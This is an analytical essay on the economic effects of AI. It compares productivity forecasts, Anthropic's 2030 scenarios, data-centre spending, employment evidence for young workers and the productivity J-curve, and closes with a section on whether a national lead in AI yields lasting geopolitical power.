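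Acemoglu thinks that even 0.66% is probably too high, because the trials tested tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reported in June that Acemoglu expected roughly 0.55% over the next decade. MIT News quotes him describing an "acceleration" at the end of 2025 and the start of 2026, with agents much better at coding and other simple cognitive tasks. But better models don't change his forecast much, because he expects firms to use them profitably in only a small part of the economy.

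### A check against history

Aghion and Bunel's main estimate is 0.68 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, but they acknowledge that their inputs are uncertain. Using the lowest and highest values they consider plausible gives estimates of 0.07 and 1.24 points.

They also compare AI with earlier technologies, without using the formula. In Europe, labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by 1.8% a year before the First World War and by 3.1% a year from 1921 to 1932, when factories were making good use of electricity. In the United States, productivity growth rose from 1.4% to 2.2% a year as computers and the internet spread from the mid-1990s. If AI has a similar effect, it will add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

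The comparison with electricity shows that gains of that size have happened before, but it assumes that AI belongs in the same class, which is the point in dispute. The timing is also doubtful because it depends on the start date. Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity. Aghion and Bunel date modern AI from the 1990s, when machine learning became the main approach, so they expect the benefits within a few years. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would delay them until the 2050s.

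The economist Jonathan Haskel took a different approach in a talk announced by MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, basing his estimates on recent trends in firms' spending on software, data and research. His central estimate was that AI would add as much as 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States but only about 0.3 points in Europe. Forecasts therefore differ partly because they cover different economies.

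Part of the remaining difference arises because the forecasts measure different quantities. Labour productivity rises when workers get more equipment, while total factor productivity does not. GDP can rise by more than either, because it also grows when more people work. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* reports recent forecasts of labour productivity gains ranging from 0.1 to about 1 percentage point a year.

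### Anthropic's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which the Anthropic Institute published in September, is the most detailed recent attempt to put the competing views into one model. It covers the United States up to the start of 2030 and compares three scenarios with an economy that has no AI.

The model distinguishes a task, such as reviewing contracts, from each instance of it. AI may review some contracts while lawyers review the rest. The model's inputs are the share of work that AI can affect, how often people use AI for that work, and how much it helps when they do.

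| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often AI is used for that work | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Total factor productivity, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
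| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, puts GDP in 2030 at $34.1 trillion in the modest scenario, $36.3 trillion in the substantial one and $44.4 trillion in the extreme one, at 2025 prices. The percentages imply GDP of about $33.5 trillion without AI.

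The productivity figures come from nearly the same formula as before. For the substantial scenario, it gives 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%. The 0.60 is labour's share of income. The 0.45 is the cost saving corresponding to the 57% gain in the table, expressed as a logarithm because logarithms make large changes easier to combine.

In the modest scenario, AI raises productivity by about as much as Acemoglu forecast, but within six years instead of ten. Aghion and Bunel's forecast of 6.8% falls between the other two scenarios. They expect AI to do 30% of the work (0.60 × 0.50), the same share as in the extreme scenario, but over ten years and with a much smaller gain on each task. The 6.8% alone gives little sign of how widely they expect AI to be used.

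All three scenarios start from the same estimate that AI was doing about 1.4% of all work in mid-2026. Korinek and colleagues used data on how people use Claude to estimate that AI could affect about 14% of work, and Census Bureau surveys to estimate that people used it for about a tenth of that. By 2030, AI's share of all work has to grow roughly threefold in the modest scenario, ninefold in the substantial one and twentyfold in the extreme one. The scenarios barely diverge until after 2027, so it will be hard to tell them apart from GDP figures before then.

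### Why GDP rises by more than productivity

In the substantial scenario, productivity rises by 3.1% but GDP rises by 8.3%. The difference is mostly extra capital, such as data centres, machines and buildings. AI raises the return on capital from 6.5% to 7.0% a year, which attracts investment, and by 2030 the capital stock is 13.8% larger than it would have been. Capital earns about 40% of income, so a rough calculation is:

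GDP gain ≈ productivity gain + capital's share × growth in capital = 3.1% + 0.40 × 13.8% = 8.6%

This is close to the 8.3% from the full model, in which a few more people are also out of work.

How much capital the economy needs depends on whether AI helps workers or replaces them. If a drafting tool makes a lawyer faster, the lawyer still does the work. If AI does the drafting alone, the economy uses more chips for the task and the lawyer can move to other work. The cost saving on the task and the rise in total factor productivity could be the same in both cases, but GDP grows more in the second, provided that the lawyer finds another job. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI works alone in half of its uses in the modest scenario, three-quarters in the substantial one and nine-tenths in the extreme one.

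The results depend heavily on how readily investors supply capital, which nobody knows. The main version assumes that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in what owners can charge for its use. If it grows by only 1%, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario falls from 32% to 21%. If investors supply any amount at the usual return, the gain rises to 43%. Average wages vary even more, from a 9% fall to a 30% rise.

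In the extreme scenario, the capital stock, normally worth about three and a half years of GDP, ends up 56% larger. The additional capital is worth almost two years of GDP, or about $65 trillion, and most of it is built in the last few years before 2030. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more capital than five years of ordinary saving would provide. They argue that investors around the world can finance computing equipment and that companies can build it within a year or two. That is reasonable for the substantial scenario, but $65 trillion seems to me a lot to finance and build that way.

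GDP also overstates how much richer people would be. The model assumes that 5% of capital wears out each year, so replacing the extra capital in the extreme scenario would use up nearly 10 points of the 32% gain. Chips go out of date faster than most buildings, so the cost would probably be higher. Almost all of the rest would go to owners of capital, because total labour income would be only 0.5% higher than without AI.

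### What the scenarios can and cannot support

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say that none can be ruled out today. The 2030 inputs are assumptions, so the model calculates what would follow if AI did 30% of all work but provides no evidence that it will. Anthropic says on its page that the extreme scenario would likely require AI that improves itself.

Readers who see three scenarios will tend to treat the middle one as the forecast, and a survey in the same paper encourages this. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI, and the typical answers gave results close to the middle, "substantial" scenario. But respondents were deeply split, with about 30% expecting AI to save no time on tasks that suit it and 49% expecting it to cut the time by at least half. Although the survey is good evidence of public opinion, it tells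 us very little about the economy in 2030.

Anthropic also has a financial interest in the subject, since it sells AI and listed its shares two months after its institute published the paper. The choice of scenarios can influence what seems normal to readers, even when every calculation is correct. But the equations and inputs are public, anyone can change them, and the modest scenario does little to promote AI. Acemoglu and other economists commented on a draft, though Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. Some thought the extreme scenario was a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects that were already visible.

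Anthropic has less control over adoption than over the other inputs to its economic model. Anton Korinek points out in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) that even astonishingly capable AI wouldn't change the economy if people didn't use it. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree, and someone who shares their view could use the model by entering a high figure for AI's capabilities and a low one for how often people use it.

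### Omissions that make the estimates too low

The basic formula counts savings on work that people already do. A new kind of medicine or service has no share of GDP before it exists, so the formula gives it no value. New products were much of what electricity and computers brought, so leaving them out probably makes the estimates too low. Acemoglu counters that some of AI's new products, such as manipulative advertising, could be harmful. These would add to GDP without making people better off.

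Faster research is a more important omission. When AI makes existing work cheaper, growth rises while firms adopt it and then returns to normal. If AI also helped researchers find new ideas faster, growth could stay higher. Aghion and Bunel leave this effect out of their estimate and call it a possible lower bound for that reason. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* mainly criticises Acemoglu for this omission, arguing that even a mild shift towards computing-based research could double productivity growth.

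Korinek and colleagues include research in their model and find that it adds surprisingly little by 2030. The share of GDP spent on research rises slowly and is the same with or without AI, so AI increases research only by raising GDP. If GDP is 5% higher, research spending is 5% higher, and ideas that would have raised productivity by 1% a year raise it by at most 1.05%. Ideas also get harder to find. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI.

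This result follows largely from how Korinek and colleagues built their model. They set the improvement in AI as an input, so research in the model never makes AI better. The model therefore can't test the feedback loop behind the fastest forecasts, and they call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound. The model still suggests that even a large increase in research may take decades to have its full effect on the wider economy.

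The basic formula also leaves out extra capital, which affects GDP but not total factor productivity. Comparing Acemoglu's 0.66% forecast for total factor productivity with a forecast of GDP therefore exaggerates the gap. Korinek and colleagues consider their modest scenario, in which GDP rises by 1.6%, only slightly more optimistic than Acemoglu's forecast.

### Omissions that make the estimates too high

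The formula multiplies each saving by what firms spent on the task before AI. But as a task gets cheaper, firms usually spend a smaller share on it and a larger share on tasks that AI can't do, so further savings matter less and less. Economists call the remaining tasks weak links because they limit total output.

The limit depends on how easily firms can use more of one task in place of another. On Korinek and colleagues' assumption, it works out at:

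highest possible productivity = 1 ÷ (share of spending on tasks that AI does not make cheaper)²

where 1 is productivity without AI. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of the work, which accounts for 18% of all spending because labour earns 60% of income. The other 82% gets no cheaper. The limit is 1 ÷ 0.82², or about 1.49, so productivity could rise by only 49% even if AI did its share of the work for nothing. The simple formula has no such limit.

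Weak links make little difference by 2030. In the extreme scenario, the simple formula gives a gain of 14.4% and the full model 13.4%. Weak links are therefore a poor reason to reject a forecast of rapid growth over the next few years, though they make it doubtful that such growth could continue for long if AI's share of the work stayed the same.

Adopting AI also creates work that trials can miss, including reorganisation and checking AI output, the second of which Frey calls a verification tax. If a trial measures how quickly people finish a draft but not how long a colleague then spends correcting it, its estimate of the time saved will be too high.

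Aghion and Bunel add that a few powerful companies could hold back growth by keeping new firms out, as they believe the largest technology companies did after the internet boom. Customers can still switch between AI models fairly easily, so the risk looks greater in cloud computing, where a few companies supply most of the capacity.

Korinek and colleagues also leave out recessions and financial crises. In the extreme scenario, nearly 18% of the people who do cognitive work are unemployed. People who lose their jobs usually spend less, which can put others out of work. If the model included this effect, GDP would probably rise by less than 32%.

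### Why the forecasts stop at 2030

Korinek and colleagues assume in their model that AI affects only cognitive work and that robots make no rapid progress at physical tasks. They stop at 2030 largely because these assumptions become harder to defend after that.

*Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review that Korinek co-wrote, explains that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all the work of producing goods, including building more machines, even if people still did all the research. Automating research would speed up that change but might not be enough to cause it. Forecasts for the 2030s and beyond therefore depend heavily on whether AI can also run factories, construction sites and power stations, which a formula built around office work can't predict.

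## What economic data show so far

AI can raise GDP through demand, when companies spend on data centres, and through supply, when people use AI models to produce more. Only the supply effect can keep making people richer after construction stops, and it is much harder to find in the data.

### The cost of the buildout

In *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) puts the cost of a 200-megawatt data center campus at roughly $8.2 billion, or about $41 billion per gigawatt. Computing equipment accounts for $5.6 billion, the building for $2.2 billion and power supply for $0.4 billion. A campus of this size uses about as much electricity as 170,000 average American households.

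The paper counts 183 gigawatts that companies would complete in the United States by 2032, which at that price comes to about $7.5 trillion. Work on another 118 gigawatts, to be completed later, would bring total investment between 2025 and 2032 to $10.3 trillion, an average of 3.6% of GDP a year. That would be a larger share of GDP than Americans spent on canals, railways, electrification, highways or telecommunications during the boom in each.

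This is the estimated cost if the buildout goes ahead, and shortages of power or chips could delay much of it. But five companies (Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet) have already raised their combined capital spending from $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Projections for 2026 exceed $800 billion, which for the first time would be more than the cash their businesses generate.

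They are therefore turning to leases, joint ventures and private lenders. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that these arrangements can make debts harder to see, and that lenders depend on a few tenants and on equipment that may soon be out of date. The investment shows that companies expect high demand for AI, which is weaker evidence than actual demand.

### Why so much spending has added so little to GDP

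The economist Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, estimates that the data-centre buildout has raised American GDP by only about 0.3% so far. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026), he used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy, a set of 284 equations covering households, firms, government, trade and financial markets. He ran the model with and without the data-centre spending above the 2015 to 2022 trend and compared the results.

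Imports explain nearly all of the gap between the spending and its effect. GDP measures what people produce inside a country:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a company spends $100 on a data centre, and $75 of that goes on foreign equipment. Investment rises by $100, imports rise by $75, and GDP rises by $25, the value of what Americans made. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending goes on imports, including about 90% of spending on computers and 10% of spending on construction.

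| | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| Van Nieuwerburgh's projected average, 2025–2032 | 3.6% a year |
| Current spending on data centres and their equipment | 2.5% |
| The part above the 2015–2022 trend | 1.3% |
| The part of that extra spending produced in the US | About 0.3% |

The other forces in the model change the result very little. Builders spend their wages, which adds to demand. But the economy is already near full employment, so the Federal Reserve keeps interest rates higher and people build fewer houses.

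Including the stock-market boom doubles the estimate to 0.6%, because shareholders who feel richer spend more. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American listed companies since ChatGPT's release. The stock-market half of the estimate is less certain, because nobody knows exactly how much of the boom is due to AI.

In the model, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second if the building boom and the share gains both reversed. That would not be a recession, but the model treats booms and busts as nearly symmetrical. A real bust could be worse if the lenders Van Nieuwerburgh describes stopped lending to other borrowers.

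Fortune (2025) reported Furman's calculation that, without investment in data centres and information technology, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of just 0.1% in the first half of 2025. This understates growth in the rest of the economy because it leaves out the investment but still subtracts the imports that came with it. In the example above, leaving out the $100 of investment but still subtracting the $75 of imports would make the rest of the economy seem to have shrunk by $75. The calculation therefore doesn't show that AI was the only thing keeping the country out of recession, as many people took it to mean.

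GDP can also understate the importance of the AI boom, as Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) argues. The boom's effect on prices is a good example. Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, find that data centres have pushed up the price of memory chips and other things they need. Software prices have risen too, perhaps partly because products now include AI features. Together these increases were large enough to raise headline inflation. Even a family that never uses AI can therefore pay more for a laptop because of the buildout.

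Other investment has weakened at the same time. Private investment excluding computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and spending on new factories dropped by 22% in a year. AI is unlikely to be the main cause of all this, but building data centres can displace other projects, such as warehouses, for example by raising interest rates.

### Has AI made the economy more productive?

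American labour productivity grew by roughly 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, which is fast by recent standards. Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who has studied information technology for decades, thinks the payoff from AI has begun. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, found no sign of AI in the figures for productivity, employment or inflation. His finding on inflation is now out of date, but it is not clear that his finding on productivity is.

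AI may not have caused the improvement. Carollo and colleagues judge that the pickup mostly began before generative AI had spread, and that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article in The Nightly, gives immigration policy as a possible explanation. If a farm worker who produces $40 an hour leaves an economy that averages $80, the average rises even though no individual worker has become more productive.

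Firms can also raise output temporarily by working their staff and equipment harder. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a measure of total factor productivity that corrects for this. That measure grew by only 0.07% over the same year. A single year of data is unreliable because economists have to estimate how hard firms are working, but it does not support the idea of a technology boom.

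AI's total effect on productivity can stay small even if AI helps a lot with the work people use it for. *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs found gains of about 30% in two particular uses but no meaningful relationship across the whole economy. The article in The Nightly gives the three numbers that connect these findings: how many people use AI, how much of their work they use it for, and how much it improves that work.

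Suppose the 41% of American workers who used generative AI for work in late 2025 did so for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week, like the executives in the four-country survey, and were 30% more productive during that time:

0.41 × (1.5 ÷ 40) × 0.30 ≈ 0.005, or about 0.5%

That averages less than 0.2 percentage points a year over the three years after ChatGPT's release, too little to distinguish from normal fluctuations. The estimate is rough because its inputs come from different surveys. But if 70% of workers used AI for ten hours a week with the same benefit, the gain would be about 5%. A small effect today is compatible with a large one later if people use AI for much more of their work.

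People use AI most in the information sector, which includes software publishing. *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), a FRED Blog post from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, finds that productivity there has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. This is the most encouraging official figure for people who expect a boom, but it may partly reflect the AI companies themselves, which Carollo and colleagues say now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. A company that sells billions of dollars of AI with a few thousand staff raises its sector's average productivity even if its customers gain nothing.

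AI's effect on productivity is hard to isolate in official statistics because the American national accounts have no line for AI. Highfill and Samuels (2026), of the agency that compiles those accounts, estimated the effect indirectly by comparing industries. In their main model, AI appears to raise productivity, but the result becomes less robust when they change their assumptions about when AI became widespread. Using executives' own reports, Baslandze and colleagues find that firms believe AI has made them more productive, but that the gains they can measure are smaller than the gains they perceive.

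### Timing people at work

A randomised trial avoids some of these problems by comparing the same kind of work with and without AI. In METR's trial, early-2025 tools made experienced programmers about a fifth slower, although they had expected the tools to make them faster.

METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with more programmers and newer tools. METR (2026) reported in February that the results were unreliable, mainly because a growing number of programmers refused to take part if they had to do some of their work without AI.

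Refusals like these can hide a real benefit. If five of ten programmers finish in half the time with AI and the other five gain nothing, AI cuts their time by a quarter on average. But if the five who benefit refuse to take part, the trial finds no effect. METR therefore thinks its new data understate the speed-up. The refusals show that many programmers now value the tools highly, but the first trial showed that programmers can like a tool without working faster with it.

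METR therefore has no reliable figure for newer tools, and the trials in customer support and professional writing are even older than METR's first trial. None of these trials measured whether employers produced more as a result. A lawyer who finishes a memo an hour early may take on another client, but may also check the memo again or go home.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

More recent evidence comes from the records of ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses these records to follow the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees each month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with, based on the same task ratings Acemoglu used.

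The records show no sign of mass displacement. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

The exception is workers aged 22 to 25, whose employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the three least exposed. Their employment in the most exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the least exposed jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

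Employment among young people has fallen mostly because firms have hired fewer of them, and base pay has hardly changed. The falls are largest in occupations where people tend to have Claude do a task for them, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with a task. Young people may be more affected because models are good at textbook knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and worse at what people learn on the job.

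Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms or allow for interest rates and remote work, and it kept growing long after interest rates peaked. But some of it opened before ChatGPT was released, around the time of the pandemic. The gap is also larger at ADP's clients, which tend to be big firms, than in national surveys.

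Comparing workers in occupations with similar levels of education also shrinks the gap, but this result is harder to interpret because exposed jobs are mostly graduate jobs. If graduates are struggling for some reason other than AI, the adjustment corrects a mistake, but if AI is the reason, the adjustment hides part of its effect.

#### Denmark and France

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, identified which Danish employers had adopted AI by surveying 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The survey covered 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software development, accountancy and teaching. Because Denmark keeps monthly records of everyone's jobs, the researchers could link the answers to pay and hours through December 2024. They then compared changes in pay and hours between chatbot users and similar workers who didn't use chatbots.

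The average difference was close to zero, and the data rule out effects larger than 2% in either direction. This was true even for people who used chatbots every day or said they saved a lot of time. Most users (85%) put the time they saved into other tasks. Chatbot users were more likely to have moved to a new occupation, and earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who moved than for other workers, but too few people moved to change the average.

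Employment of young workers has also declined in AI-exposed occupations in Denmark. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use cut back on young workers no more than other workplaces did. This counts against AI as the cause, because if chatbots were replacing junior staff, the employers using them should have cut back more.

AI could still be reducing junior hiring in ways the Danish data would miss. A firm may stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work soon, or because it has lost business to a competitor that uses AI, and in either case it would count as a non-adopter. The Danish records also end in 2024, before agents could do much, and the American gap has widened since. These explanations are still untested, however, and the Danish result is the best evidence so far on firms that had adopted AI.

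More recent French data look similar. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 article for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Yet total employment at firms that use AI intensively is no different from that at other firms. The article also reports that fewer contracts are ending. When fewer people leave their jobs, there are fewer vacancies, which most affects people who don't yet have a job. A slow labour market could therefore produce some of this pattern even without AI.

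#### Were the graduates of 2026 worse off?

The summer of 2026 was a good time to check whether AI is shutting young people out of work, because AI was much more widely used than in earlier years. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined unemployment among Americans aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree, using the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households. Graduates' unemployment always rises by nearly two percentage points in June, July and August, so the study compared those months with the same months in the previous four years.

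They found no spike, and unemployment did not rise significantly compared with the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

This finding and the payroll study's can both be right, although they seem to conflict. If a graduate can't find work as a programmer and becomes a hotel manager, there is one fewer young person in an exposed job, but unemployment doesn't rise. The household survey also includes fairly few recent graduates, so it could miss a modest rise in their unemployment.

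*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that the household survey also shows young workers' employment in exposed jobs falling relative to that of older workers and to employment in other occupations, although the number of young people in exposed jobs has barely changed. In the paper's earlier comparison periods, employment in these jobs fell for both young and older workers. The recent split by age is therefore unusual, which is some evidence that AI is a cause.

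The workforce as a whole shows less change. A Brookings analysis with Yale's Budget Lab found that the mix of occupations stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Yale's October 2026 update still found no clear link between AI and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Carollo and colleagues call the effects on jobs small and mixed, with some evidence of harm to people early in their careers. That seems about right, though the most worrying data series is still getting worse.

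### Computers, factories and the J-curve

People who expect a boom argue that these small numbers may reflect a delay like the one seen with computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", and American productivity growth sped up about eight years later.

The economic historian Paul David offered an explanation in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned shafts under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Factories were several storeys high to keep the shafts short, and managers placed machines according to how much power they needed. At first, many owners just replaced the steam engine with an electric motor, which saved some fuel but left the factory working as before.

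The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. The change required new buildings and new habits, and few owners would tear down a factory that still made money. Manufacturing productivity took off only in the 1920s, about forty years after the first central power stations opened. Even then, electricity drove only a little over half of factory machinery.

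A firm that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else makes real but limited savings, much like the owner who replaced the steam engine. On this argument, large gains will come when firms reorganize their work around AI, for instance by letting agents handle routine insurance claims from start to finish and training staff to deal with the disputes.

Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson turned this idea into a theory of measurement, the productivity J-curve. Firms adopting a major technology spend time on training and reorganisation. National statistics count that time as a cost but mostly don't count the know-how it creates as output, so productivity looks lower than it is. Later the know-how raises sales, and productivity looks higher than it is, because the statistics never recorded the investment in that know-how.

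A firm with 100 workers and $10 million in sales might move five of them to redesigning its work around AI. If sales then fall to $9.5 million, measured productivity drops by 5%, even if the redesign is worth more than the lost sales. If the five return to their normal work two years later and sales reach $11 million, productivity appears to have jumped by about 16%. On a chart, the dip and rise look like the letter J.

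Some of Humlum and Vestergaard's findings from Denmark fit the dip. Employers were paying for training and for their own chatbots, and workers had new tasks such as checking AI output and writing rules for its use. Pay and hours had not changed.

Some benefits may also never appear in the statistics. RAND lists quality improvements and the output of services among the things economists find hardest to measure. If a doctor uses AI to reach a better diagnosis in a visit of the same length and price, recorded output may not change. GDP leaves out most of what free chatbots are worth to their users.

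### When does a delay stop being an excuse?

A sceptic can reply that a lag can excuse any disappointing result. Falling productivity can be read as the dip, flat productivity as the end of the dip, and rising productivity as the boom. We also remember electricity and computers because they eventually paid off. Supersonic airliners were technically impressive and had poor early returns too, but those returns never improved.

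This is a fair criticism of how people often use the argument. Even spending on training and reorganisation is not conclusive evidence, because firms also spend money on reorganisations that fail. But Brynjolfsson's claim that the upturn has begun can be tested against later data.

A forty-year lag could explain today's weak figures, but it is inconsistent with forecasts of explosive growth by 2030. There are good reasons to expect a shorter lag for AI, because firms can rent it over the internet and don't have to replace their buildings. In that case, the evidence should also appear sooner.

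The J-curve can be tested on individual firms, without waiting for gains across the whole economy. Each firm goes through its own dip, so those that adopted AI seriously in 2023 and 2024 should come out of it first. The Danish study could not test this because its data on firms' sales stopped in 2022, but later records will make the comparison possible.

| What to measure | If AI's benefits are only delayed | If they are simply small | Reasonable date |
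|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker at early adopters and similar firms, through 2027 | Early adopters pull clearly ahead | Little or no difference | 2029 |
| Productivity by industry through 2028, leaving out companies that sell AI | Growth rises first where people use AI most | No such pattern | 2029 |
| US total factor productivity, adjusted for how hard firms are working, averaged over 2027–2029 | About 1.7% a year or more | Close to the usual 1% | Early 2030 |

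The 1.7% is the normal rate plus about 0.7 percentage points a year, Aghion and Bunel's main estimate. It is a three-year average because a single year proves little. The gain Acemoglu forecasts, less than 0.1 points a year, would be too small to detect in this average. A national result close to 1% would therefore be evidence against a boom, but it would not show that AI had no effect.

Comparing firms that adopted AI early with other firms is the most useful of these tests, but also the easiest to get wrong, because well-run firms tend to adopt new technology early and would probably have grown faster anyway. Researchers would need to compare early adopters with firms that were growing at the same rate before 2023, or find cases where something close to chance decided which firms got the tools first.

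Data on young workers should arrive sooner, because Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, promise monthly updates of their main results. If AI is causing the gap, it should keep widening as agents spread, and by the end of 2027 it should be larger at firms that use agents heavily than at firms that don't. If the gap closes while AI use keeps rising, a weak market for graduates will look like the better explanation. A widening gap would be weak evidence about productivity, because a firm can stop hiring juniors without producing more.

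## Whether a lead in AI gives a state lasting power

A state gains power from AI only if AI gives it an advantage over its rivals that lasts long enough to use. Some strategists expect the first state with much stronger AI to gain a lead that nobody can undo. But if rivals can copy each advance within months, being first may give a state very little advantage. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks power goes to the state that spreads a technology most widely through its economy, whoever invented it.

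### A lead that nobody can undo

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, explain how a lead could become permanent. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.) Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. AI agents do work that used to need people, so a state's economic strength comes to depend on how good its AI is and how many chips it can run it on.
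2. AI takes over AI research. Ten thousand copies of a strong AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed, might speed up progress only tenfold overall, but that would still fit a decade of progress into a year.
3. The result is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, which speeds up every kind of military invention.
4. The state that has it uses the new weapons to dominate its rivals, who can no longer catch up.

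The dominance in step 4 could be partial or complete. A state with partial dominance could subdue rivals whose nuclear weapons still worked, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed their critical infrastructure. A state with complete dominance, or a "strategic monopoly", could also remove the protection that nuclear weapons give its rivals, for example by locating every missile submarine.

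This last step is the most doubtful. A state that worked out how to find submarines would still have to make the sensors and place them across the oceans. A rival a few months behind might have the same design before the sensors were in the water. The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe in hospitals and firms affect armed forces too. A cyberweapon would avoid most of these delays, but a nuclear-armed country could still retaliate after losing its power grid.

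The atomic bomb is the obvious comparison. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but it could not stop the Soviet Union from blockading Berlin or building its own bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues could fairly reply that superintelligence, unlike a bomb, would invent the next weapon.

*Superintelligence Strategy* doesn't advise any state to try for a monopoly on advanced AI. It argues that rivals would sabotage the attempt, through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres, and calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. States have a mixed record of stopping rivals' nuclear programmes this way. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but didn't act, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

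Rivals would also have to know when to act. Even METR's evaluators, who had Anthropic's cooperation, could give only a wide range for how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would probably know less, so it could attack a project that posed no threat or notice a dangerous one too late.

### Power through wide adoption

Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that how broadly countries adopt general-purpose technologies decides which of them rise, according to *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review by Wellisz (2024) for the International Monetary Fund. The book challenges the idea that countries rise by being first in a few new industries.

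If a country uses a new technology to raise output by half in an industry making up 4% of its economy, its total output rises by 2%. If its rival raises output by only 10%, but in industries making up 60% of its economy, the rival's total output rises by 6%. To do that, the rival needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to each industry, but few brilliant inventors.

Ding finds this pattern in several industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and other chemicals, yet the United States became the largest industrial power. Ding credits the spread of machine tools across American industries and the wide training of mechanical engineers. A century later, Japan led in consumer electronics and many people expected it to overtake the United States, but the United States made wider use of computers.

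Ding applies the theory to the rivalry between the United States and China in Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025). The theory favours the United States, because Ding thinks China is much worse at spreading technology than people usually assume (ChinaTalk, *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*). But most American firms still use AI lightly or not at all, so an American advantage in adoption is not guaranteed.

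The earlier estimates of AI's economic effect suggest how much adoption matters. In Aghion and Bunel's main estimate, AI adds 0.68 percentage points a year to productivity growth. At that rate, a country that got every model three months before its rival, and used it equally well, would be about 0.17% more productive (0.68 × 0.25). If both countries got the models at the same time but the rival gained half as much from them each year, the productivity gap would reach about 7% after 20 years.

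That calculation assumes ordinary growth and wouldn't hold if AI research accelerated in the way Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Ding's history can't rule out such an acceleration, because machine tools and computers didn't do the research that improved them. Ding also studies only a handful of cases, all of which took decades.

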